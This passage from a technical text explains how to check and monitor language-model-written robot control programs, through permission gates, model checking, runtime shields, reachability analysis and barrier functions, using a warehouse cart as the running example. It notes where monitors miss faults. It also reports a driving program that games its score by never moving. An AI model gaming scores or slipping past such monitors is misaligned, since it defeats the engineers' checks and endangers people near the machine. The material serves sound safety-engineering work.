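The gate must take its measurements from its own sensors or from software that the control code cannot alter. Otherwise a program could call `dock()` in the middle of the corridor and supply a false distance to justify it.

### Clamping or rejecting a command

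A gate can reject an out-of-range request or clamp it to the nearest permitted value. DrivingBench moved from rejecting to clamping. An early version took whole paths as input and rejected those the car could not follow. The model then had to try again, often repeatedly, and each attempt took another round of model time while the car kept moving or waited.

The final version clamps requests to what the car can do and rejects only speeds above the ceiling. Ramabadran and colleagues recommend this approach, but they did not run a controlled comparison, and they also changed much of the interface during development.

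Their system also shows that rejecting a command can be dangerous, because the previous command keeps running. The model sends steering and speed together, so if the speed is too high for a sharp turn, the whole command is rejected and the car continues as before. A rejection is less of a problem in Talk2Drive, because the conventional driving software keeps steering and braking with the old settings.

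Clamping can hide evidence that a program is wrong. Suppose the cart's code should request 0.3 m/s but gives the speed in centimetres per second, as 30. A clamp reduces this to the gate's maximum of 1.5 m/s, which is five times the intended speed. Rejecting the value and braking would be safer and would leave a clear error for the engineer to find.

Clamping can also change the direction of travel. A request for 1.5 m/s forward and 0.4 m/s to the left sends the cart about 15° left of straight ahead. If the gate cuts only the sideways speed to 0.2 m/s, the angle drops to about 8°, and the cart may hit an obstacle the program was steering around. Halving both speeds preserves the direction and slows the cart.

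A program should at least be able to detect when it gets less than it requested. DrivingBench reported the measured steering on the same scale as the request. In its trials, requests for the full 180° at the steering wheel reached a median of about 130°. A model could see this difference and start its next turn earlier.

The cart's permission scope uses both clamping and rejection. The cart's code requests 1.5 m/s from a standstill, which breaks the limit on changes of speed. If the gate rejected that request, the cart would never start, so the gate clamps the change and lets the speed rise over 1.5 seconds. A value outside the range in the table has no such ordinary explanation, so the gate rejects it and brakes the cart. Braking suits a cart in a corridor, but a drone needs a different response because it has to stay in the air.

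### Broad or narrow primitives

The engineer also chooses how much work each primitive does. A broad primitive such as `set_velocity` can produce many kinds of motion, and the control code has to specify the right one. A narrow primitive does one job. For example, a `follow_corridor` function could handle all the steering and accept only a destination.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, tested how this choice affects success. They gave 12 language models seven simulated tasks for robot arms, such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill, with 100 trials per task at each level:

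| Level | Functions available | Information about objects | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Human-designed, such as finding an object's position or a way to grasp it | Exact, from the simulator | No |
| S2 | The same | Estimated from camera images | No |
| S3 | Basic, such as computing the joint angles for a hand position | Estimated from camera images | Yes |
| S4 | The same as S3 | Estimated from camera images | No |

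Average success rose at every step from S4 to S1. Some of that rise isn't due to the functions, because S1 also supplies exact positions and S4 removes the examples. Comparing S2 with S3 is more informative. The models did better with the human-designed functions at S2 than with the basic functions at S3, even though only the basic functions came with examples.

The basic functions allowed more varied behaviour. For example, one program was written to try a broader search for a stain, and then for brown liquid, if its first method could not locate a brown spill. Feedback also helped Gemini 3 Pro, which did better with basic functions than with human-designed ones when it could revise its program between runs and read descriptions of what had changed. However, it had only one attempt with the human-designed functions. On a real robot, safeguards have to cover the movements in every extra attempt.

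These results are good evidence that narrow primitives are easier for models to use correctly, but weaker evidence about safety, because the benchmark measures completed tasks and not collisions or excessive force. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may depend less on human-designed functions.

Narrow primitives can also be easier to check for safety. For a real AgiBot G1 robot, Fu and colleagues provided one function that moves it forward 1 metre and others that turn it by 45°. With one forward move and a turn in each direction, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences of five calls, and software can check each one against a map. If the code could instead set any speed within a range, software could not list every possible sequence.

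With `follow_corridor`, an engineer would write and test the cart's steering once, so the model's code would no longer contain the reversed sign. But the cart could not move aside for a cleaning trolley until someone added a primitive for that, and a mistake in `follow_corridor` would affect every program that uses it.

Narrow rule languages take this idea further. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *μDrive*, designed one for cars that run Apollo, an open-source driving system from Baidu. A rule can look like this:

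```text
rule "More care around vehicles in the rain"
trigger
    vehicle_detected
condition
    is_raining
then
    decrease_max_speed(10)
until
    vehicle_no_longer_detected
end
```

The trigger starts the rule if the condition holds, and the event after "until" ends it. While the rule is active, it lowers the maximum speed by 10 km/h by changing a setting in Apollo's planner. The planner still chooses the path, and another part of Apollo turns that path into steering and braking.

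*FIXDRIVE* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to write µDrive rules from the record of a drive that broke a traffic law or ended in a collision. The system computes a robustness value over time, as in the example of the cart's gap, to find the violation and the near miss before it. GPT-4 then receives text and pictures of both moments and proposes a rule in a fixed format, which keeps the syntax valid.

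This takes less than 15 minutes and costs about $0.08 per violation. It happens between drives, so the model's slowness does not affect driving and an engineer has time to read the rule. Sun and colleagues report that the rules improved traffic-law compliance, collision avoidance and trip completion in their test scenarios without harming normal driving. The method aims to make a repeat of the violation less likely but does not prove that the new rule will prevent one.

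### Permitted calls with the wrong values

A rule can use only permitted actions and still be unsafe. One example rule from Wang and colleagues raises the maximum speed by 10 km/h on a motorway in Madeira if there is no rain, fog or snow. µDrive checks a rule's conditions when its trigger occurs, in this case when the car enters the motorway, and the action lasts until the car leaves. If it starts to rain on the way, the higher maximum stays in force unless another rule changes it.

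The benchmark program that started driving towards a stationary car also used only permitted functions. It requested exactly the speed limit, so a speed-limit check would have accepted the request.

The cart code with the reversed sign passes the gate for a similar reason. It requests a sideways speed, in m/s, equal to half the cart's distance from the centre line in metres. At 0.27 m, the request is 0.135 m/s, well below the 0.2 m/s limit, and it changes slowly enough to stay within the limit on how fast the speed may change. The request would exceed 0.2 m/s only after the cart reached 0.40 m, about six seconds after the start, when it would already have passed its 0.30 m position limit.

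A tighter range would not solve this. If the cart is 0.27 m to the left of the centre line, a correct program requests 0.135 m/s to the right, and the faulty one requests 0.135 m/s to the left. The permission scope has to allow both, because the cart may need to correct its course in either direction. To identify the wrong request, a safeguard has to check which side of the line the cart is on.

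## Checking the program before it runs

The gate checks one command at a time. Before the cart moves, an engineer can check the whole program and spend minutes doing so, because nobody is at risk yet. The table lists the checks from fastest to slowest. They should run in that order so that a program with a missing bracket fails before it takes up simulator time.

| Check | What the engineer must supply | A cart mistake it catches | A cart mistake it misses |
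|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing and types | Nothing beyond standard tools | A missing bracket, or text in place of a number | A call to a function that is not in the permission scope |
| Primitives and their arguments | The list of calls and their permitted ranges | A requested speed of 30 m/s | The reversed sign |
| Simulation | A simulated corridor, starting positions and a pass mark | The reversed sign, if the cart starts off centre | A person entering the dock at a moment nobody simulated |
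| Formal verification | Precise rules and a model of the world | An unsafe order of events that testers did not think of | A scanner that fails to detect a person |

Most of the effort in checking a program before it runs is human work rather than computing. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, audited 174 Python programs that a language model had written to control a simulated steel rolling mill. The audit, which included mathematical proofs, took a median of 0.05 seconds per program, but the team first had to write 11 rules for the mill and build software to check the programs against them.

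### Reading the code without running it

A parser finds the missing bracket. A type checker finds a call such as `wait("0.05")`, which passes text where the function needs a number.

Another tool compares each call with the permission scope. It rejects `back_away_quickly()`, which is not on the list, and `set_velocity(forward=30, left=0)`, which is out of range. The gate would block both later, but by then the cart might be halfway down the corridor.

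Arguments that the program computes are harder to check. In `left=-0.5 * offset`, the value depends on a sensor reading. Interval analysis handles this by working with the range of values a variable can take. If the corridor is wide enough for the cart to be 0.8 m from the centre line, the sideways speed can range from −0.4 to 0.4 m/s, which exceeds the permitted 0.2 m/s. The tool would warn about this line, and the engineer could add a limit to the program.

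### VeBot: a small language and a map that fills in

VeBot makes these checks easier by giving the model a smaller language than Python. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, built it for a household robot with wheels and an arm. In their Robot Control Language, each command is one complete robot action, while conditions and loops follow Python's grammar. A short program looks like this:

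```text
slam;                        # start building a map
goto 1, 4, 90;               # x, y and the direction to face
items = get_objects;         # list what the camera detects
if "remote" in items:
    grasp "remote";
```

A compiler checks the program at three levels. It splits the text into valid words and numbers, then checks that they form valid commands, so `goto 1, 4;` fails because the direction is missing. Finally, it checks each command's requirements. Variables must have values before the program uses them, arguments must have the right type and range, and `slam` must come before `goto` because the robot cannot navigate without a map. The compiler continues after an error, so the model receives all the errors at once, each with its line number and cause.

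The compiler builds a control-flow graph from a program that passes. Each node holds commands that run one after another, and arrows show which node can run next. The `if` above creates two arrows, one to the node with `grasp` and one past it.

Some facts are unknown before the robot moves. The spot at (1, 4) may be in a room that the robot has not mapped, and nobody can say which arrow to follow until the camera has looked for the remote. VeBot therefore does the rest of its checking in stages. It follows the graph from the start and tests each command against the current map and the robot's state. For example, `forward 3` fails if there is an obstacle less than 2 m ahead, and `grasp` fails if the object is out of the arm's reach. There are four possible results:

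- If the command passes, VeBot adds it to the list of approved commands and updates the robot's expected position.
- If the command leads into an unmapped area, VeBot replaces it with a move to the nearest reachable point on the map. The robot looks around from there, and VeBot checks again.
- If the next arrow depends on something the robot has not yet observed, the robot carries out the approved commands first.
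- If the command would cause a collision or cannot work, VeBot returns the reason to the model, which rewrites that part.

The researchers compared VeBot with three methods that generate Python, using five language models and 35 simulated tasks. VeBot succeeded on more than 88% of the tasks with every model, and no other method reached 60%. They also ran 15 tasks on a real robot in a one-room home. The table shows how many of these succeeded with the smallest model and with GPT-4o.

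| Method | Qwen-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies, one attempt | 3 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Code as Policies, with Python's error messages returned to the model | 5 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| ProgPrompt, which also has the model write its own checks | 5 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| VeBot | 12 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

The last three methods allowed up to five rounds of repair. Code counted as successful if it ran without a program error or a failure during execution, so a robot that brought the wrong bottle without bumping into anything could still count as a success. The comparison changed the language and the checks together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Still, an 8-billion-parameter model with VeBot beat GPT-4o without it, which suggests that a small language and precise error messages can make up for a weaker model, at least in avoiding errors of this kind.

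VeBot checks a movement against the map just before the robot makes it, so the check does not account for someone who steps into the way afterwards. Nie and colleagues leave the handling of unexpected changes in the environment to future work.

### Simulation before release

Checking a program's text reveals little about how the machine will move. Li and colleagues' SemaPLC writes programs for factory controllers. It and the competing methods scored within 10 points of each other on a measure of program structure. When the researchers ran the programs on a live controller and compared their behaviour with a reference, the competitors averaged between 22.4 and 31.4 points, while SemaPLC averaged 52.2. In another example from the survey, checks on the code missed that a suction gripper released its load at the wrong height, but a simulator for industrial robot arms revealed the error.

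A simulation needs a pass mark and a varied set of cases. *T³ Planner* (Li and Zhao, 2025) has a model write a motion controller, then checks its syntax and runs it on a library of cases prepared by experts, including tight deadlines and awkward obstacle layouts. Each case has an STL formula, and the controller passes only if the formula's robustness is above zero in every case. For the cart, the cases should include starts 0.2 m to the left and right of the centre line, a person standing in the dock and a person walking into it.

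If the simulator resembles the real site, passing in simulation is fairly good evidence that a program will work there. ReSkill, which rebuilds each real task in simulation from one human demonstration, succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. Replaying recorded data can give much weaker evidence. Li and colleagues cite a controller for robotic endoscopy that looked sound in replay but failed all 16 physical insertion attempts, each of which ended in an emergency stop.

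### Two tests of driving code

*LangProp* (Ishida, Corrado and colleagues, 2024) shows why recorded data can mislead. The system used GPT-3.5 to write driving programs for CARLA, a driving simulator. Each program received the exact positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and returned a steering angle and a speed of 6, 1 or 0 m/s. The system ran many versions of the program, scored each one and kept the best. It then sent these to GPT-3.5 to rewrite, along with the cases they had handled worst.

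At first, the score measured only how closely a program matched an expert driver's decisions in recorded drives. The resulting program got a perfect mark for avoiding traffic violations but completed 0% of the test routes, because the car never moved. Its code returned a speed of zero whenever the current speed was close to zero. This usually matches the recordings, since a stopped car is usually still stopped a moment later.

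The researchers then scored programs on their own drives in the simulator, with a penalty for collisions and other violations. Programs that stood still now produced more and more bad examples and fell in the ranking. The best program scored 80.9 out of 100 on the test routes, compared with 95.2 for the team's own hand-written driver. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The problem with the recordings does not depend on the model, because any method that selects code by its score can select code that exploits a gap in the scoring.

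Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, put more checks before the simulator. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, write a C++ function for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The code first had to have the right structure, compile, satisfy a static analysis tool that applies the car industry's MISRA coding rules, and pass unit tests, which compare its output with the expected output for chosen inputs. Over three runs, the model needed an average of 16.3 attempts to pass everything. Unit tests took eight of these, more than any other check. The researchers withheld the details of failed tests from the model so that it could not simply write code to fit the tests.

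The code then drove a car in the CARLA simulator behind another car whose behaviour varied at random. A monitor with access to the true positions checked the gap and the acceleration against requirements based partly on ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control. All three versions stayed about 10 m behind the other car, mostly between 8 and 12 m, and kept their braking within 5 m/s².

This is a sensible order of checks, but the evidence covers only three programs and one function, and none of it comes from a real car. The fixed target of 10 m would also be a problem at higher speeds, because the requirements include a minimum time gap and 10 m is one second of travel at 10 m/s but only half a second at 20 m/s. Kirchner and Knoll leave mathematical guarantees and tests on real roads to future work.

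### Model checking the cart's docking

Model checking tries every possible sequence of events within a simplified model, while simulation tries only some. The engineer describes the program and its surroundings as a state machine, and a tool called a model checker looks for any path to a forbidden state.

Suppose the engineer adds a primitive, `dock_is_clear()`, to the cart's permission scope, and the model writes this ending for the cart's program:

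```python
# the cart has followed the corridor to 2.0 m from the dock
if not dock_is_clear():
    cart.set_velocity(forward=0, left=0)
    wait(0.10)
cart.dock()
```

The program has five states. In DRIVE it follows the corridor, in CHECK it calls `dock_is_clear()`, in WAIT it brakes and waits, in ENTER it drives into the dock, and in PARKED it has finished. Either there is a person in the dock or there isn't, which gives ten combined states. PARKED is separate from ENTER so that a worker may collect the parcel afterwards. The rule is:

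```text
G( ENTER -> !person )
```

The engineer also has to say how people behave. Assume for now that a person in the dock may stay or leave, but nobody walks into an empty dock. The model checker starts in DRIVE, follows every possible transition and finds this counterexample:

| Step | Program | Person in the dock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DRIVE | Yes |
| 2 | CHECK | Yes |
| 3 | WAIT | Yes |
| 4 | ENTER | Yes |

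The program sees the person, waits a tenth of a second and drives in anyway. A tester might miss this if the simulated person always leaves promptly. The repair changes one word, `if` to `while`:

```python
while not dock_is_clear():
    cart.set_velocity(forward=0, left=0)
    wait(0.10)
cart.dock()
```

WAIT now leads back to CHECK instead of to ENTER. The model checker has explored every path and found that the program can reach eight of the ten combined states. ENTER with a person in the dock is not among them, which proves that the program can't reach that state. The real cart needs about 0.9 m to brake from 1.5 m/s, so it would wait about 1.1 m from the dock.

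The proof depends on what it assumes about people. If someone may walk into the dock at any time, the checker finds a new counterexample: the dock is empty in CHECK and occupied in ENTER. Rewriting the program does not help, because any program can act only on readings it has already taken. A person also has time to walk in between the two states. If the cart slows evenly from 1.5 m/s to a stop over the last 2.0 m, the approach takes about 2.7 seconds, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 4.3 m in that time. The engineer could install a barrier that keeps people out until the cart has parked, or add a safeguard that monitors the dock during the approach.

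### Turning generated programs into automata

*Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) describes software that builds a state machine from a generated Python program, because drawing one by hand for every new program would be slow. The software parses the program into a syntax tree, which shows how its statements are nested. It then applies a fixed rule to each construct, such as `if` or `while`, and joins the pieces to form the state machine. It combines the state machine with a model of the surroundings in which anything can change at any step, so a pedestrian may appear at any time. A model checker called NuSMV then tests the combined model against the safety rules.

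In one test, GPT-4o-mini wrote two programs that turn a small wheeled robot right at a junction. The rule was:

```text
G( pedestrian -> X !publish_velocity )
```

Under this rule, a robot that sees a pedestrian must not send a speed command in the next step. One program stopped for a pedestrian but then drove on without checking again, much like the cart with `if`. The checker returned a counterexample in which another pedestrian arrives after the stop. The other program passed. Because the rule applies to the step after the sighting, a program can satisfy it even though pedestrians may appear at any time. The rule does not cover someone who appears in the same step as the command.

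A second test involved a robot that fetches a backpack and may ask for help only when both a person and the backpack are in the room. The counterexample is a sequence few testers would think of: a person takes the backpack away and says no, and the robot asks the next person for it without checking that it is still there.

The number of states can grow quickly. With 10 yes-or-no observations, the surroundings have 1,024 possible states, and with 30 they have more than a billion. NuSMV can process many states together, but large models can still become impractical. Yang and colleagues therefore offer a theorem for building long tasks from short programs that have already passed. It makes two assumptions:

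- Each program satisfies the rule on its own.
- No handover from one program to the next breaks the rule.

Two programs that are each safe alone can break the rule when one runs right after the other. For example, a program for following the corridor might end just as the robot sees a pedestrian, and the program for turning right might then start by sending a speed command.

These conditions are sufficient for rules about two consecutive steps, such as the pedestrian rule, but not for every safety rule, although the theorem covers safety rules in general. For example, the cart may call `dock()` only once per trip. Two programs that each call it once would both pass, and the handover between them would be harmless, but the combined program would call it twice. For rules that depend on what happened much earlier, the engineer should check the whole sequence.

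The researchers also used the checker to improve the model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, continuing its training on 100 programs that had passed. On driving tasks similar to the training examples, nearly all its programs then complied with the rules, though putting one good example in the prompt worked about as well. On new tasks with two other robots, fine-tuning raised the probability of a compliant program by an average of 30 percent. *LAD-VF* (2025) leaves the model unchanged and uses the verifier's feedback to rewrite the prompt. Both methods lead to fewer rejected programs, but every new program still has to be checked.

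Some teams have the language model write the state machine as well. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, describes a system in which a language model writes C code, a NuSMV model of that code, and a mapping between the two that makes it easier for a person to compare them. Fixed conversion rules like those of Yang and colleagues are safer, because a language model can leave the same step out of both the code and the state machine. However, fixed rules handle only the constructs that someone has written a rule for.

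### What a proof covers

The cart's state machine contains no steering, so a program with the reversed sign would pass. Proving something about the steering requires a tool that handles arithmetic, such as Z3, the solver that Siboni and colleagues used. The engineer could require that the cart never steers away from the centre line:

```text
for every offset from -0.8 to 0.8:   left * offset <= 0
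```

With the reversed sign, Z3 could return an offset of 0.02 m and a sideways speed of 0.01 m/s, whose product is positive. With the correct sign, it would prove the rule for every offset in the range. But the proof assumes that a positive offset means left of centre. If the function returns positive offsets when the cart is right of centre, the proof still succeeds but the cart steers into the wall.

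A proof covers only the program and the model of the world, so it doesn't rule out failures caused by faulty perception, by a primitive that behaves differently from its description (such as `dock()` on a wet floor), or by a rule that doesn't match what the engineer meant. For example, if a stack of parcels hides a person from the scanner, `dock_is_clear()` returns the wrong answer and the repaired program drives in, as the proof allows.

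Rules can also be incomplete. For all 174 of their programs, Siboni and colleagues proved that the mill would never roll the steel too thin. But no rule required progress, and the best program got stuck in 5 of 42 unfamiliar cases. In one, it had to roll a slab to 2 mm and had reached 5.400015 mm. The mill could remove up to 3.4 mm in one pass, so the remaining 3.400015 mm was slightly too much for the program's finishing step. The program instead requested a pass of 0.5 mm, which the simulated mill ignored because it was under 1 mm. The slab's thickness stayed the same, so the program repeated the request until the run ended.

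The cart's safety rule has the same gap. If a person never leaves the dock, the repaired program waits until its 120-second limit without breaking the rule. A cart that never left its charger would also satisfy the rule. The engineer needs a second rule, such as requiring the cart to park within 10 seconds of the dock becoming clear.

The checking software can also be wrong. An early version of the rolling-mill audit kept outdated values for code it could not translate, so it "proved" one rule for 63 programs from a number that never changed. The researchers found and fixed the error, and concluded that verification tools need tests of their own.

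### Proof in a small language or tests in a large one

The strongest argument for a small language is that the checker can analyze all of it. Siboni and colleagues' programs were ordinary Python, with arrays and helper functions that the translator for Z3 could not handle. For the best program, Z3 proved three rules and the other seven were left to testing. Tests with 200 random inputs and seven special cases missed a violation of one rule. If 1.5% of inputs trigger an error, 200 random tests will miss it about 5% of the time, and they will usually miss much rarer errors.

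Formal languages also make impossible requests easier to recognise. Li and colleagues describe a comparison on a four-legged robot given 52 navigation commands, 12 of them impossible. Lang2LTL, which translates commands into temporal logic, handled all 52 correctly, refusing to move for the impossible ones. Code as Policies, which writes Python, behaved acceptably for 23 and did not explicitly recognise the impossible ones, but it coped better with reworded commands.

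The argument for Python is that someone has to add each new action to a small language, as with narrow primitives. Much of the difficult code is also inside the commands, where VeBot does not check it. Tests in a good simulator run that code and include the friction, delays and sensor noise that a state machine leaves out. In *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (2026), one model writes a robot controller, and another revises the code or the prompt until the controller passes a suite of tests in simulation. The robot then runs the finished controller without a language model.

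The model that wrote the code should not also write the tests. Li and colleagues cite a study of factory control programs in which tests written by a language model ran most of the code but often checked for the wrong result.

A small language is the better choice for the cart, because the cart needs only a few actions and doing them in an unsafe order could injure someone. A robot arm that has to learn unfamiliar tasks needs something closer to Python. Its engineer can still prove simple properties of the program, such as a limit on speed or reach, and rely on simulation for the rest.

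## Monitoring and correcting commands while the program runs

Checks made before the program starts cannot determine where people will be when the cart arrives, so the cart also needs a safeguard that operates while the program runs.

### Where the monitor sits

A runtime monitor compares the running system with a specification. It can watch the program's calls, the commands on their way to the motors, or the machine's measured motion.

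| What it watches | A cart mistake it catches | A cart mistake it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to primitives | A second call to `dock()` in one trip | `dock()` braking too late on a wet floor |
| Commands to the motors | A speed request that is too high for the distance to an obstacle | Motors that go faster than the request |
| Measured position, speed and distances | A drift towards the wall, whatever its cause | Any mistake that has not yet affected the motion |

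A safety filter usually combines the last two. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), an aerospace tutorial, places the filter between the main controller and the machine. The filter takes in the measured state and the desired command, and sends out a safe command as close as possible to the desired one.

The filter does not depend on how the controller chose its command, so engineers do not have to verify the filter again when the controller changes. This is very useful if a language model rewrites the program between trips.

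The monitor needs its own process because a crash or an endless loop in the control code would otherwise stop the monitor too. It should also have its own sensors where possible. If the control code and the monitor both rely on `offset_from_centre()`, and that function reverses left and right, the monitor will accept the wrong steering. If a second scanner is too expensive, the monitor can at least read the raw data from the shared one. This avoids errors in the control code's software, but a dirty lens would still affect both programs.

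### Reporting, blocking and modifying

A monitor that only reports problems relies on someone else to respond. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The student could not respond to the cockpit warning or the instructor's repeated radio calls to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, then levelled the wings and pulled up.

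Reports are still useful for finding faults after a trip, or when a person has time to act. But the cart covers 2.0 m in a second at full speed, so a person watching a screen will usually react too late.

A monitor can block a command or replace it. Blocking works well for discrete actions such as `dock()`, since the cart can brake and wait. But blocking a speed command may leave the previous speed in effect, as happened in DrivingBench, so a monitor for continuous motion should always send a safe replacement.

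### Tracking rules with an automaton

Rules about the order of actions need a monitor with memory. The cart may call `dock()` only once per trip, which in LTL is:

```text
G( dock -> X G !dock )
```

Software can turn this formula into an automaton with three states: no call yet, one call made, and rule broken. Before passing on a call, the monitor looks up the state that call would lead to. The first `dock()` moves the automaton to "one call made". A second `dock()` would lead to "rule broken", so the monitor refuses it.

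*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to robots whose actions a language model chooses one at a time. People write the constraints in English, GPT-4 translates them into LTL, and experts check the formulas. The monitor tests each proposed action against the combined automaton and rejects it if no later sequence of actions could satisfy the rules. For example, if the robot must close the fridge after opening it, the monitor lets it open the fridge but doesn't let it end the task until the fridge is closed.

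After a refusal, the language model receives an explanation and proposes another action. The researchers tested this on a Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in two tasks with up to ten constraints each:

| Method | Task success | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 53% | 55% |
| Constraints given to the model in its prompt | 98% | 34% |
| Safety Chip | 98% | 100% |

When GPT-4 was given more than five constraints only in its prompt, it broke at least one in every run. This is good evidence against relying on a prompt alone, at least for GPT-4. The 100% rate of runs without a violation is weaker evidence about real deployments, because the experiment assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures, and gave every method access to the states of the objects. When experts did not check the formulas, the rate fell from 100% to 94% in simulated household tasks,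 and to 84% in a simpler test with four rooms.

Safety Chip's method is harder to apply to a program written in advance. A model that chooses one action at a time can respond to a refusal, but a program continues to its next line unless it contains code to handle the refusal. If the monitor refuses `dock()` and the next line reports a delivery, the cart will report the parcel as delivered while still in the corridor. The monitor should therefore return an error that stops the program or sends it to a recovery routine the engineer has checked.

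Like AgentSpec's fixed rules, Safety Chip's constraints also cover only the hazards that someone anticipated.

### SafeTap: replacing the command

Refusing one action at a time may not be enough if the surroundings can force a violation later. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) addresses this by computing the monitor's responses in advance for a system that controls a simulated four-legged robot. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 turns an instruction such as "trot slowly and turn left" into a short string of bits that encodes the gait, speed, turn and posture. Another string describes the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind and battery.

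The rules use LTL with numerical comparisons. One rule limits the speed to level 3 out of 15 on slippery ground, and another forbids galloping on steep slopes. Before the robot moves, software models the problem as a game between the surroundings, which set the terrain and other conditions, and a monitor called a shield, which sets the final command. The software searches for a strategy for the shield that satisfies the rules however the surroundings change within stated limits. If none exists, the engineer learns before deployment that the rules cannot be enforced.

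While the robot runs, the shield looks up each proposed command in the finished automaton and replaces it if necessary. This took about 0.1 ms per step, and the robot received a new command every 20 ms. Across 480 simulated runs of 20 seconds each, there were no violations with the shield. Without it, a person's instructions led to 495 violations and a language model's instructions led to 560.

Giving the planning model explanations of the shield's corrections reduced its violations, counted before correction, to 356. The model still proposed unsafe commands, so the explanations could not replace the shield.

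A correctly built shield should allow zero violations, since it enforces the rules by construction. However, the shield lowered the robot's average speed by about a third when the instructions were vague or strange, such as "Show us how nervous you are".

The speed rule also limits the commanded speed, not the robot's actual speed. A real robot that runs onto ice at level 12 cannot slow to level 3 in 20 ms, even if the shield sends that command immediately. Preventing a fall requires calculating how the robot will move.

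### Computing every state the machine could enter

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the machine could enter after a given command, allowing for uncertainty in its sensors and motors. The command is safe if this set contains no collision and the machine can still stop afterwards.

Suppose the cart's speed is between 1.45 and 1.55 m/s and its brakes decelerate it at 2.0 to 2.4 m/s². It brakes at the next check, so it travels for 0.25 s before slowing down. The shortest and longest stopping distances are:

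```text
shortest: 0.25 × 1.45 + 1.45² / (2 × 2.4) = 0.80 m
longest:  0.25 × 1.55 + 1.55² / (2 × 2.0) = 0.99 m
```

The safeguard has to use the longer distance. With the 0.5 m limit, a stationary obstacle must be at least 1.49 m away.

This calculation needs a reliable model of the brakes. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, used recorded data instead. They drove a small wheeled robot in an empty area for 600 steps and recorded its commands and motion. The robot then navigated among obstacles as follows:

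1. GPT-4o received the robot's position, its scanner readings and the goal, and proposed forward and turning speeds for the next three steps.
2. Software fitted a simple linear model to the recorded data near the planned motion and computed the positions the robot could reach. It enlarged this set to allow for noise, the model's errors and gaps in the data.
3. If the set touched an obstacle, the software adjusted the speeds to move the set away from it, then checked again.
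4. If it could not find a safe plan in time, the robot followed its last safe plan, which ended in a stop.

The safety proof follows the same steps. The robot starts in a safe state, and it only adopts plans the software has found safe. If the latest plan fails, the previous one still brings the robot to a stop. The robot had no collisions in the reported timing tests.

The proof assumes that the obstacles stay still and that the robot senses all of them at once, so it does not cover a person who walks out of a doorway. It also assumes that the recorded data give correct bounds on how quickly the robot's behaviour can change. Data from a dry floor may not give correct bounds for a wet one.

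Computing time limits how far ahead the robot can check. On a laptop processor, the analysis took 0.04 s with three obstacles and three steps, but 0.22 s with five obstacles and ten steps. The cart has 0.05 s between checks and takes 1.25 s, or 25 such steps, to stop from full speed. To check that far ahead, it would need longer steps, a faster method or a simpler description of its motion.

### Control barrier functions

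For a machine as simple as the cart, an engineer can work out the safe set in advance. This is the set of states from which the machine can still avoid harm with the braking or steering it has. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but is already outside its safe set.

A control barrier function, usually written *h*, is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the cart and a stationary obstacle at distance *d*, it is:

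```text
h = d - 0.5 - 0.25v - v²/4
```

*h* is the distance left after subtracting the 0.5 m limit and the stopping distance at speed *v* from *d*. At *d* = 1.25 m, setting *h* to zero gives *v*² + *v* − 3 = 0, so the highest permitted speed is about 1.30 m/s. At 1.5 m/s, *h* would be −0.19 m, so the cart would stop 0.19 m too close to the obstacle.

| Distance to the obstacle (m) | 2.00 | 1.44 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
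|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest permitted speed (m/s) | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0 |

The filter could do nothing until *h* reached zero and then brake hard. A barrier condition makes the intervention smoother by limiting how fast *h* may fall:

```text
continuous time:  dh/dt >= -α h
discrete time:    h(next check) >= (1 - γ) h(now),   with 0 < γ <= 1
```

When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. It must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it must not fall. The discrete form suits a computer that checks the machine at intervals. With *α* = 1 per second and a check every 0.05 s, *γ* is about 0.05, so *h* can lose up to about 5% of its value between checks.

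As the cart approaches the obstacle, *d* shrinks at speed *v*. Inserting this into the continuous condition gives an upper limit on the acceleration *a*:

```text
a <= (α h - v) / (0.25 + v/2)
```

At 1.5 m/s the denominator is 1. With *α* = 1, the cart may hold this speed when the obstacle is 3.0 m away. If it is still travelling at 1.5 m/s when it gets closer, it must brake at a rate of at least 0.44 m/s² at 2.5 m, 0.94 m/s² at 2.0 m, and 1.5 m/s² at 1.44 m, where *h* reaches zero. The highest of these rates is within the cart's limit of 2.0 m/s². With *α* = 10, the filter would not change the speed until 1.59 m and would then require nearly all of this braking within 0.15 m.

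These figures ignore the cart's 0.2 s response time, so the filter should predict the cart's position and speed 0.2 s ahead and apply the condition to the predicted state. As a backup, it should command a full stop if the measured *h* falls below zero. Because *h* allows for the time between checks, the cart still stops at least 0.5 m from the obstacle, provided it does not speed up before the brakes act.

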